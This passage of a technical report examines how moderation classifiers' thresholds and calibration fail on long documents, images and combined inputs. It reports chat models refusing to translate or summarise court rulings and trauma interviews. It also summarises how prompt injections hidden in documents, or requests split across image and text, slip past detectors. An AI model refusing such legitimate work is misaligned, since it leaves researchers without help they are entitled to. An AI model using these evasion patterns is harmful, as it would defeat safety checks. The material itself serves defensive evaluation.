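Suppose the classifier flags 1 per cent of harmless passages, and a document has 40 passages whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one passage triggers a false alarm is

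$$1 - 0.99^{40} = 0.33$$

A threshold that flags one harmless chat message in 100 would therefore flag a third of the insurer's harmless 40-passage files. The next table shows how the false-alarm rate per document rises with length, and how low the rate per passage must be to keep the rate per document at 1 per cent.

| Passages in the document | Harmless documents flagged | Rate per passage needed for 1% of documents |
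|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 40 | 33% | 0.025% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.010% |

Passages in the same document aren't independent. If one page of a surgeon's report triggers a false alarm, the next page probably will too, so the false alarms cluster in fewer documents. At an average false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per passage, the share of 40-passage documents wrongly flagged could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if all the passages in a document always got the same result, to 40 per cent, if no document ever had more than one false alarm. The insurer would have to test whole files to find the actual share.

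File length also affects how likely a flagged file is to be harmful. Suppose 1 per cent of the insurer's files are harmful, each containing one harmful passage, and the classifier catches 70 per cent of harmful passages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among 10,000 files of one passage each, it flags 70 harmful files and 99 harmless ones, so 41 per cent of the flagged files are harmful. If every file has 40 independent passages, it flags about 80 harmful files and 3,277 harmless ones, and the share drops to 2.4 per cent. About ten of those 80 harmful files are flagged only because of a false alarm on another passage.

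Averaging the scores instead would create the opposite problem. If the passage containing the threat scores 0.9 and the other 39 score 0.01 each, the average is 0.03, well below any threshold a deployer is likely to use.

Researchers already use the any-passage rule on large collections. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) ran a classifier on every sentence of several text collections and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was. It labelled 5.75 per cent of documents toxic in C4, a web collection already filtered with a word list by its creators. If each C4 document had 20 independent sentences, flagging 0.3 per cent of sentences would produce that figure. Some of the flagged documents presumably are toxic, so the 5.75 per cent isn't a false-alarm rate.

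*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), an experiment on language models, ran into the same effect by accident. Its prompts contained up to 1,024 opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. At the largest size, two Chinese providers rejected most or all of the prompts: Z.ai rejected every one, and Moonshot rejected seven out of eight. Neither identified the offending text. The researchers repeatedly removed paragraphs and traced Moonshot's rejections to three, one about a class of Taiwanese frigates, one about a purged Chinese intellectual and one about a Hong Kong activist.

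Three paragraphs in 1,024 is a rate of 0.3 per cent. A random sample of 64 paragraphs from the same pool would include at least one of the three about 18 per cent of the time, and a sample of 512 nearly 88 per cent of the time. The blocked subjects suggest political censorship rather than a judgement about harm, so the case is evidence about how length affects blocking, not about severity scores.

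### Documents that report or quote harm

Professional documents often have to describe injuries, crimes and abuse. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* allows for this by assigning level 0 to violent, sexual or hateful terms that appear in journalistic, scientific, medical or similar professional contexts that suit most audiences. By that standard, blocking an ordinary clinical note is an error.

Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on Azure has made such errors. *MedAlign* (2023), a set of clinicians' questions about health records, reports that the filter blocked the phrase "she pushes out the nipple with her tongue", which describes a baby having trouble breastfeeding. The filter stopped at least one version of GPT-4 from answering 44 of the 303 questions (14.5 per cent). This isn't a rate per document, because the researchers tested several versions and some processed each record in many pieces,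 so a single question could give the filter many chances to block text.

*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* gives a rate for shorter documents. Researchers sent 200 emergency-department notes to GPT-4 on Azure, and the content filter prevented a usable response for three (1.5 per cent). With so few notes, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 4 per cent.

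Even the same clinical text can get different results. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system for answering clinical questions in which a content filter silently returned nothing for 11 cases, though retrying usually worked. None of these medical studies reports the scores behind the blocks, so they can show that a filter makes mistakes on clinical text, but not how far its scores are from the true frequency of harm.

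*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4 per cent of texts on social issues. These included many descriptions of television police dramas, which were flagged for violence. Those flags aren't obviously false alarms, because a plot summary of a murder investigation does depict violence, which is all that OpenAI's violence category requires. Even if the score is right about the category, it may not justify blocking the document.

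The labels used to build and test classifiers contain the same ambiguity. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed a guard model's errors on OpenAI's public moderation dataset and found that some apparent misses were personal accounts of accidents, sports injuries or past self-harm, which the dataset labels unsafe and the guard model rated safe. A customer's description of a car crash on a claim form is the same kind of text. A classifier trained to match those labels could be well calibrated on the dataset but would flag much of the insurer's ordinary work.

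Quoted slurs in court records are another problem. A judge in a discrimination case may write out the slur a supervisor called a worker, since the word is evidence. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pile of Law*, a collection of legal and administrative text, that offensive terms in modern legal writing appear mostly in quotations. A filter based on a word list flags these quotations along with direct insults.

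Splitting documents into passages can remove the context that distinguishes quoting offensive words from using them. Henderson and colleagues note that if a quotation in training data takes up most of a model's 512-token window, the model processes the offensive words as if the writer had used them directly. The same can happen to a moderation classifier when a slur is in one passage and "the plaintiff alleges" is in the one before. A deployer can reduce the risk by letting passages overlap, though this creates more passages and so more chances for a false alarm.

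Even a suitable severity scale doesn't guarantee calibrated scores on archival text. Arnett and colleagues used a language model to rate about two million samples of historical text from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm, with 0 for texts that mention stereotypes or violence objectively. Violence had the highest share of ratings above 0, and the researchers note that all the models they tried were very sensitive to any description of violent events. In one set of old newspapers, they also found many uses of "bitch", all referring to a female dog or other animal.

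False-alarm rates on legal material vary enormously between classifiers. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark that covers several fields, gives these rates for one of its sets of harmless legal items:

| Classifier | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 82.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 87.5% |
| ShieldGemma (2B and 9B) | 0% |
| OpenAI's current moderation model | 2.5% |
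| Azure AI Content Safety | 0% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 15% |

The published rates could come from a set of as few as 40 items, so the gap between 0 and 2.5 per cent may be a single item. Chance can't explain the jump from 0 to 100 per cent between the first two versions of Llama Guard. A rate of zero isn't necessarily good, because a classifier that flags nothing never raises a false alarm, and ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items in Hu's comparison. On a second legal set, Azure again flagged none of the harmless items and Bedrock flagged 9.2 per cent.

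Chat models also sometimes refuse to work on such documents. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to translate or summarise passages from Swiss criminal rulings. They chose the 100 most severe passages from 648 that contained an obscene, sexual or violent word. Qwen3 never refused, while GPT-OSS refused 14.7 per cent of summary requests. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6 per cent of translations into French but only 1.9 per cent into German, although the underlying passages were the same.

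Refusals were more common in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), which used language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44 per cent of requests on average, even though the researchers had stated their purpose. Explicit language and African American English made refusal more likely, and one racial slur almost guaranteed it, even when the speaker didn't mean it as an insult. Neither study gives a false-alarm rate for a classifier, because refusals come from the chat model itself and are not moderation scores. But the triggers are much the same as those that cause errors in classifiers.

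It isn't always easy to predict which documents will set off false alarms. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's system for finding patterns in conversations, showed that the company's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, which rarely contain anything like the violence in a police report. An insurer that tested only its most graphic files could miss false alarms on routine paperwork.

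A classifier can also miss harm in documents when it doesn't resemble abuse in chat. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that most earlier tests in specialised fields looked for false alarms, whereas its own test set targets misses. The set contains 2,275 financial, medical and legal items, and the pipeline behind it produces harmful requests concealed in technical jargon. Correct labels are still hard to establish. People with banking experience checked the financial labels, but the researchers lacked the resources for a similar check of the medical and legal ones.

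### Moving a threshold from prompts to documents

Biswas ran the closest published test of setting a threshold on prompts and then using it on documents. The test used prompt injection detectors, which assess whether a text contains hidden instructions, not how harmful it is. The documents were emails and tables in digital form, so OCR errors could not have caused the results.

Biswas set the threshold of each of three released detectors so that it flagged 1 per cent of 399 harmless prompts. He then applied the same thresholds to 778 harmless documents and to documents with an inserted instruction. Some of these instructions had openly harmful wording, and others were worded innocently but were still meant to redirect the model reading the document.

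| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Attacks missed in prompts | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Attacks missed in documents, harmful wording | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Attacks missed in documents, innocent wording | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

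The false-alarm rate rose for every detector, but by very different amounts. A deployer who expected 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless documents would get about 270 from the smaller Prompt-Guard model and nearly 4,000 from ProtectAI. ProtectAI's extra alarms didn't bring better protection. Its AUROC fell from 0.882 on prompts to 0.444 on documents with harmfully worded attacks, so it ranked those attacks slightly below harmless documents on average, and a new threshold can't change that ranking.

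Biswas emphasises how confident the detectors were about the attacks they missed. He calls this confidence "severity", though it has nothing to do with how bad the content is. It averaged between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. The thresholds almost guarantee this result, so it is weaker than it looks. A detector with a threshold of 0.004 misses an attack only when the score is below 0.004, so its confidence in every miss must be above 0.996.

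The calibration error on attacks alone is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the threshold. When the larger Prompt-Guard model scored documents with harmfully worded instructions, its overall ECE was 0.062, but its error on attacks was 0.907, so its average score for those attacks was only about 0.09. Its overall ECE on prompts had been 0.302, so an evaluator who looked only at overall ECE would conclude that calibration had improved on documents. Attacks made up 40 per cent of the prompts but only 7 per cent of these documents, so they had less effect on the overall ECE for documents.

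Although the same model scored these attacks so low, it caught 78 per cent of them because its threshold was even lower. Its AUROC was 0.894, so the scores were still fairly good for ranking, though useless as probabilities. A deployer who had used a threshold of 0.5 would have missed nearly all the attacks.

A fourth detector shows this separation even more clearly. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, whether each text contained an injection, and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its score. On documents with innocently worded attacks, it had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5 per cent of the attacks at the threshold set on prompts. It flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless documents, a tenth of the rate on prompts. Qwen's threshold was too strict for documents, whereas ProtectAI's was far too loose on harmless ones, so moving every threshold by the same amount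 wouldn't have helped.

The miss rates may partly reflect truncation, because Biswas put each instruction at the end of its document and cut every input at 512 tokens. The detector would not have read the instruction in any document over that limit, just as Bedrock's image filter would not read the threat in the insurer's letter.

Truncation can't be the whole explanation, though. In a separate test, Biswas placed the same innocently worded instructions in 600 characters of surrounding text, short enough to avoid truncation. ProtectAI's average score was 0.600 when the surrounding text was meaningless padding and 0.007 when it was a coherent document.

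## What happens when the harm is in an embedded photo?

If the insurer uses OCR to convert each page of a claim file to text and scores only the text, the classifier misses any harm shown in a photo without words. To detect that harm, the insurer needs a classifier that accepts images. Reusing the text threshold for it is easiest, but that makes sense only if a given score indicates the same severity for a photo as for a message.

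### Microsoft's three rubrics

Microsoft defines severity separately for text, images, and images with text. The image classifier returns only four of the eight text levels: 0 (safe), 2 (low), 4 (medium) and 6 (high). The classifier for images with text can return all eight levels, but Microsoft defines only those four bands for it, so a deployer can't look up how a 4 differs from a 5.

The definitions also differ in substance. For violence, they are roughly as follows:

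| Level | Text | Image | Image with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low) | Violence in fact or fiction, not very graphic and not endorsed | Violence with little gore; flags of extremist groups | Violent or graphic fiction that doesn't glorify violence |
| 4 (medium) | Threats, violent fantasies, medium gore | Moderately graphic violence; force used to dominate or intimidate someone | Threats, violent fantasies, moderately graphic violence |
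| 6 (high) | Descriptions of extremist groups or mass killings; high gore | Explicit violence with high gore; killings by terrorist groups | Extremist propaganda; praise for terrorist killings |

The text and image scales agree best on gore, with medium gore at level 4 and high gore at level 6 on both. They disagree on extremism, so a deployer who blocks at level 4 would block a text that describes an extremist group but allow a photo of the group's flag. Threats are level 4 in text but have no close equivalent on the image scale. The nearest definition covers pictures of one person intimidating another, but a photo sent to intimidate its recipient may not show anyone being intimidated.

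Even a harmless caption can change an image's severity level. A very gory video game screenshot seems to fit the high level for images, which depends on how explicit the violence is. With a caption, the same screenshot seems to fit the low level for images with text, as long as nothing glorifies the violence.

Some text thresholds have no exact equivalent for images. A deployer who sets the threshold at level 5 blocks text rated 5 or higher but only images rated 6 or higher, because the image classifier never returns a 5. If the image classifier groups neighbouring levels as the short text scale does, a photo that deserves a 5 gets a 4 and isn't blocked.

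### One filter strength for text and images

Amazon's Bedrock platform goes further and uses the same threshold, set as a filter strength, for text and images when a deployer turns on both checks for a category. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* argues that a company with separate text and image filters may end up with different thresholds and categories, so that it blocks a description of something harmful but allows a picture of it.

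One setting solves that problem only if the confidence levels mean the same thing for both kinds of input. AWS's evidence that they do is two requests about getting around a company's network security. One was a diagram with a request to explain how to implement the methods in it, and the other was text only. Both triggered the filter with what AWS calls "uniform confidence scores". Two requests can't show that scores agree in general. The filter strength was also High, which blocks content at any confidence level above NONE, so the blocks alone show only that both confidence levels were above NONE. AWS reports an accuracy of "up to 88%" for harmful multimodal content but gives no calibration figures.

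A large benchmark gives some idea of how badly a shared decision rule can fit. *SingGuard* (2026), from the security lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, tests the lab's own guard model and several rivals on about 40,700 images without text and 13,700 images with text. The rates below follow from the published precision, recall and item counts:

| Guard model | False alarms, images alone | False alarms, images with text | Misses, images alone | Misses, images with text |
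|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-8B | 14.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 11.5% | 0.4% | 27.9% | 7.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 0.2% | 47.0% | 33.3% |

Each guard applied the same rule to inputs with and without text, but flagged at least 20 times as large a share of the harmless items when there was no text. The benchmark's harmless images are meant to look sensitive, so an insurer's false-alarm rates would differ. The guards also missed harm more often on images alone, so raising the threshold for images would reduce false alarms but let even more harm through.

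Bedrock's deployers can partly work around the shared setting. AWS lets them apply filters to images only, so an insurer should be able to create one guardrail for text and another for images, each with its own filter strengths. It would still need labelled photos to choose the strengths for images.

### Detection varies with the kind of image

Even among images, results depend heavily on the subject. The SingGuard team also ran guard models on public image sets, again without any accompanying text. These are some of the F1 scores:

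| Guard model | Pornography | Crime scenes | Violence | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.8284 | 0.7188 | 0.1875 | 0.0025 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.8491 | 0.6150 | 0.6724 | 0.6634 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.7271 | 0.6667 | 0.7391 | 0.7627 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.8731 | 0.6713 | 0.9913 | 0.9162 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.9189 | 0.9231 | 1.0000 | 0.9717 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision, from Meta, did reasonably well on pornography but failed almost completely on weapons. Its F1 score for weapons was 0.0025, which means it caught about one weapon image in 800 if every image it flagged was actually harmful. On the same assumption, it caught about one violent image in ten. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a similarly low F1 of 0.0048 for the model on a different set of harmful images.

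A difference in policy may be part of the explanation. Meta built the model to moderate conversations about images, and a photo of a gun with no conversation doesn't obviously break a rule. SingGuard also had an advantage because its developers trained it on images of weapons, crime scenes and violence. Several models scored 1.0 on the violence set, so that test was probably easy for any model with suitable training.

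These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but they show that an insurer can't test a guard on one kind of photo and assume the result holds for another. Accuracy in identifying the type of harm can also change with the input. *ProGuard* (2025), which introduces a rival guard, reports that Llama Guard models were notably less accurate at this task on images, with or without text, than on text alone.

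Words inside a photo cause a separate difficulty. Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, describe a commercial child-safety system that first classifies the picture and detects objects in it. It then uses OCR to extract any words and passes those words, together with the names of the objects, to a language model. The developers tested it themselves, only on sexual content. From a public benchmark of 1,054 such images, they picked out 44 whose safety depended mainly on embedded text. Of these, 25 were harmful:

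| System | Harmful images caught, of 25 | Harmless images flagged, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 | 14 |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 |

ShieldGemma 2, Google's image classifier, flagged 84 per cent of the harmful images but also 74 per cent of the harmless ones. Its precision was 60 per cent, compared with the 57 per cent that flagging all 44 images would have given. LlavaGuard, an academic guard model, caught 56 per cent of the harmful images, but with only 25 of them the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 75 per cent. Even KidsNanny's perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 86 per cent.

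Panchal and colleagues quote ShieldGemma 2's developers as saying that harm arising from the combination of picture and text is "beyond the scope of our detector". Panchal and colleagues also cite research on a possible cause, which found that vision-language models tend to focus on the people and objects in a scene and neglect words laid over it. An insurer could meet this problem with a screenshot of threatening messages or a photo of graffiti on a customer's wall.

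### What is known about calibration on images

The most useful calibration figures are for ResponseGuard, a guard model introduced in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* The paper's sole author both built and tested the model. ResponseGuard takes a request, a response and sometimes an image, and returns only a probability of harm, with no written reasoning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015.

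The paper compares it with GuardReasoner-VL, the reasoning guard whose scores were 0 or 1 in 99.8 per cent of cases. With scores this extreme, raising the threshold does little to help a deployer who needs a strict limit on false alarms. When false alarms were limited to 1 per cent, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall. Saturated scores are also badly calibrated unless the guard is nearly always right, because the ECE of a guard that gives only scores of 0 or 1 equals its error rate.

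ResponseGuard's tests covered both text and images, but the paper gives only one ECE for all of them. It does give some other results separately:

| ResponseGuard | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in the verdict | 0.895 | 0.835 |
| Share of verdicts that were correct | 0.847 | 0.799 |
| Difference | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| Precision | 81.7% | 67.7% |
| Recall | 87.1% | 81.9% |

The first three rows are encouraging. ResponseGuard was less accurate on images than on text, but it was also less confident, so its overconfidence was about the same. Its ECE must be at least the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, which is 0.048 on text and 0.036 on images. The ECE could be higher on either, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the averages.

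ResponseGuard's precision, however, was lower on images, where about 32 of every 100 flagged items were false alarms, compared with about 18 on text. Some of that difference may come from the share of harmful items in each test set. But the averages above measure confidence in the label, so they could look similar for text and images even if a harm score of 0.8 meant something different for each.

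The paper also reports error rates for the half of cases in which ResponseGuard was most confident. Those verdicts were wrong 4.1 per cent of the time on text and 8.4 per cent on images. If the same confidence cut-off applied to both, a confident verdict was about twice as likely to be wrong on an image as on text.

The author suspects the cause is the vision encoder, which converts an image into numbers for the language model. Both ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL use an encoder that their developers left unchanged during training. In GuardReasoner-VL, only about 6 per cent of the attention behind the verdict went to the image, whereas an even spread would have given it 47 per cent. However, attention may not show what a model relies on, and nobody has tested whether retraining the encoder would help.

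No published study appears to report the same safety classifier's ECE separately for text and images. ResponseGuard's model, code and data are public, so anyone could calculate both figures for it.

*SafeLens* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.054 for the first stage of a video guard, which passes uncertain cases to a slower second stage. That suggests reasonable calibration on its validation videos, but it doesn't show whether the same confidence would be reliable on a photo or a message. SingGuard similarly stops after its first verdict if it is confident enough, and its team warns that this confidence may be poorly calibrated under distribution shift. If the guard confidently missed the harm in an unfamiliar kind of photo, it would skip the slower check.

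Outside moderation, researchers have made nearly the comparison that is missing. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, gave ten vision-language models the same problems in two forms. A mathematical function, for example, appeared as a graph in one version and as an equation in the other. The models stated their confidence in each answer. These are some of the ECEs:

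| Model | Problem as image | Problem as text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |

Nine of the ten models were worse calibrated on images, and OpenAI's o3 was the exception. Because the content was the same in both forms, Xuan and colleagues could rule out the possibility that the images contained harder problems. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the problems came from mathematics, chess, science and algorithms. Judging harm is a different task, and a guard's score comes from token probabilities or a trained output rather than stated confidence. A similar experiment in moderation would need pairs such as a photo of an injury and an equally detailed written description.

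Removing the image can also cause miscalibration. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that vision-language models were severely miscalibrated on text-only inputs, even when they remained fairly accurate. If an insurer replaces its text classifier with one that also accepts images, its old threshold for text may no longer work.

### The same photo under different policies

Clinical and news photos are as prone to concept shift as the wound photo in an injury claim, because one deployer may allow a photo that another forbids.

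In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards can adapt to the deployer's rules. They wrote 28 policies for settings such as medical education, journalism and family products. One policy allows nudity only in medical or educational images, while another forbids it everywhere. The policies also exempt contexts such as news reporting and document scans. The researchers paired 265 images with different combinations of policies to make 2,000 test items. For 262 of the images, the right answer was "allow" under some combinations and "block" under others.

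The main measure pairs two items that have the same image but opposite correct answers, and a guard model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A guard that ignores the policy gives both items the same verdict, so it scores 0. Tossing a coin for each item would score about 25 out of 100. The six existing guard models scored between 1.6 and 10.5, worse than tossing a coin. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6.

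Ordinary accuracy measures partly hid the problem. The smaller version of GuardReasoner-VL had an F1 of 59.2 per cent on the benchmark but a paired score of 3.2. It could often recognise a risky image but not apply the rule that made the image acceptable.

Song and colleagues also trained their own guard on pairs of policies that disagree about the same image. The larger version scored 72.1 overall and 70.4 on policies absent from its training. The smaller version's score dropped from 79.0 to 50.5 on unfamiliar policies. The images were deliberately close to the policies' boundaries, so existing guards would probably do better on ordinary photos. Fixed rules determined the correct answers from facts that three vision-language models had recorded about each image. People who judged a sample of the items without seeing these answers agreed with them 88 to 90 per cent of the time.

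Supplying the policy with each request can make a score fit the deployer's rules only if the guard follows them. When the SingGuard team tested models on newly added rules, the best version of its guard caught 57 per cent of the items that a new rule had made unsafe. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, caught 38 per cent.

Even a guard that follows the policy needs information about where a photo came from, but a system that extracts photos from a file and scores them one by one discards it.

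### Harmless parts that are harmful together

Scoring the parts of a file separately can also miss harm that arises only when they are combined. In an example from Microsoft's rubric for images with text, the photo shows a person with Parkinson's disease, and the caption is a complaint that "this guy" sent and withdrew a friend request 45 times in 15 seconds. Neither is harmful alone, but together they mock the man's tremor, and Microsoft rates the pair medium severity for hate.

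Two separate classifiers can miss such combinations even if both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the insurer receives three kinds of captioned photo:

| Photo | Caption | Items | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front door | "The lock was forced" | 990 | 0 |
| A repaired car | "See you soon" | 990 | 0 |
| A front door | "See you soon" | 10 | 10 |

The last kind is a threat, because the door belongs to the claims handler. Of the 1,000 photos of front doors, 10 are part of a threat, so a calibrated image classifier gives each photo a score of 0.01. A calibrated text classifier gives "See you soon" 0.01 for the same reason. If the insurer uses the higher of the two scores, all 1,990 items get 0.01, and no threshold can separate the threats from the rest. A classifier that receives the photo and caption together could separate them, at least in this simple case, but in practice it would also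 need information about whose door it is.

A guard that accepts both images and text may not combine them well. The SingGuard benchmark includes a set of attacks, many of which split a harmful request between an image and a text that each look innocent. GuardReasoner-VL's recall was 92 per cent on ordinary images with text but 37 per cent on the attacks. SingGuard's own recall fell only from nearly 100 to 92 per cent, but its developers had trained it on attacks of this kind. The set also includes other kinds of attack, such as scrambled images, so split requests may not explain the whole drop in recall.

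Several photos in one file can combine in the same way. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested services and models on images that are harmless individually but harmful as a group, joined into a single picture:

| Service or model | Harmful groups caught | Harmless groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16% | 3% |
| Baidu | 22% | 3% |
| Alibaba | 10% | 5% |
| Tencent | 30% | 17% |
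| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 10% |

The commercial moderation services missed at least 70 per cent of the harmful groups. The general-purpose models did much better, which suggests that the images contained enough information to recognise the harm. OpenAI's service doesn't check images for some categories of harm, which may partly explain its result.

An image or text that looks alarming alone can also prove harmless when the two are considered together. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) uses 428 pairs in which the image or the text may look unsafe alone but the whole is benign, such as a scene from fiction. A claim file contains many similar pairs. A photo of a smashed windscreen with blood on the seat looks much less like a threat next to a police accident report, but a classifier that receives only the photo can't use that context.

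## Can the system recognise inputs it was not built for?

A deployer could avoid relying on badly calibrated scores if the system detected inputs unlike those it was built for. The largest differences are easy to detect. The insurer can usually tell from the file format whether a customer has uploaded a photo, a scan or a typed document, and can give each type its own classifier and threshold. Subtler differences, such as a new kind of form or an unusual subject, call for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a group of methods for recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. In tests on documents, the standard detectors failed to flag most of the unfamiliar pages.

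### Routing by file type

A single PDF can contain typed text, scanned pages and photos, so the insurer should route each page or picture separately. It can check whether each page has a machine-readable text layer and is in colour, and how many words the OCR software finds on it.

Simple properties like these can be very informative. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had to convert all their test documents to greyscale because colour alone would have revealed which collection a page came from. When they also gave a simple text classifier the OCR software's count of words on the page and the share that looked handwritten, its accuracy on handwritten pages from new sources rose from 65.9 to 93.8 per cent.

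It may be possible to detect poor legibility in a similar way. When Larson and Leach ran two OCR programs on the same pages, the two outputs typically had 87 per cent of their words in common for letters, but only 9 per cent for handwritten pages. An insurer could treat low agreement as a warning that the text is unreliable, but would need to test how well this works on its own files.

None of these checks would distinguish a typed witness statement from a typed letter of complaint. To tell them apart, the deployer needs a method based on their content.

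### Measuring unfamiliarity

An OOD detector gives each input a number for how familiar it looks, and the deployer sets aside inputs on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest class probability. If the classifier computes a logit $z_i$ for each of $K$ categories, the confidence is

$$\max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A document classifier's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any category, such as 0.97 for "invoice". The hope is that when a page fits none of the categories, the classifier will spread its probability over several of them, which lowers its confidence.

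This helps little when a moderation classifier has only two labels. The highest probability is then the classifier's confidence in its chosen label, so the detector sets aside only items with harm scores near 0.5. A harmful letter scored at 0.01 has a confidence of 0.99, so the detector doesn't set it aside. The larger Prompt-Guard model gave the attacks in documents an average score of about 0.09, so their average confidence would have been at least 0.91. GuardReasoner-VL gives almost every item a score of 0 or 1, so with a guard like this the detector would set almost nothing aside.

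The energy score also uses the logits, but keeps information about their size:

$$E = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1, and with this sign convention a higher energy score means a more familiar input. Suppose a guard model gives one message logits of 12 for "safe" and 7 for "unsafe", and another message logits of 5 and 0. The gap is 5 both times, so both messages get a harm score of 0.007. Their energy scores are about 12 and 5. If familiar messages usually have energy scores around 12, the second message looks unfamiliar even though its harm score is the same.

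A third family of detectors ignores the classifier's output. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called features, and similar inputs tend to have similar features. The detector stores the features of known examples and measures how far a new input is from them. With $f(x)$ for the features of input $x$ and $x_i$ for the stored examples, one version is the cosine distance to the nearest example:

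$$d(x) = 1 - \max_i \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x_i)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert f(x_i)\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the new input's features point in the same direction as those of a stored example, and it grows as the directions diverge. Because the distance doesn't depend on the classifier's verdict, this method can flag an item that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* compared common detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and found that a simple cosine distance worked best. Distance methods have also had some success on document images. In a small test in *COMBOOD* (2026), a nearest-neighbour detector misjudged 79 of 500 images, while a method that combines nearest-neighbour distance with a statistical model of the training data misjudged 39.

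Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, argue that training a general language model for one task damages the features a detector needs to recognise unfamiliar text. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, call language models without such training "near perfect" at recognising text from another domain. Their result probably depends on how different the domains are. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* tested eight methods and found that they weren't sensitive enough to catch every kind of shift.

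### What a deployer can run

Commercial moderation services rule out some of these methods because they return only a score, a level or a verdict:

| Method | What the deployer needs | Possible with a closed service? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Class probabilities | Only if the service returns them |
| Energy score | Raw logits | No |
| Distance in the classifier's own features | The model's internal values | No |
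| Distance in another model's features | The input and a set of reference examples | Yes |

An energy score can't be computed from log-probabilities, even if a service returns them for every token. The probabilities add up to 1, so the formula would give zero for every input.

A deployer can always compute features with a separate general-purpose model. The deployer won't have the vendor's training data, but it can use the chat messages on which it chose its threshold as the reference set. The distance then measures how far a file is from the inputs on which the deployer has checked the scores, which is arguably more useful than the distance from the training data. For the insurer, however, almost every claim form would be far from the chat messages, so the detector would flag nearly everything until the insurer added claim files to the reference set. Adding them makes sense only after the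 insurer has checked the scores on them.

Sometimes it is enough to know whether a whole collection has changed. To confirm that a test set differed from a model's training documents, *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (2026) used a statistical test on image features and a simple classifier that predicted which collection each page came from. An insurer could run the same checks each month on its incoming files, though detecting a change wouldn't show which files had bad scores.

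### Tests on unfamiliar documents

Researchers evaluate OOD detectors with the AUROC, which here measures how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. They also report the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection (FPR95), which is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. Lower is better. A "false positive" here is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts, not a false alarm in moderation.

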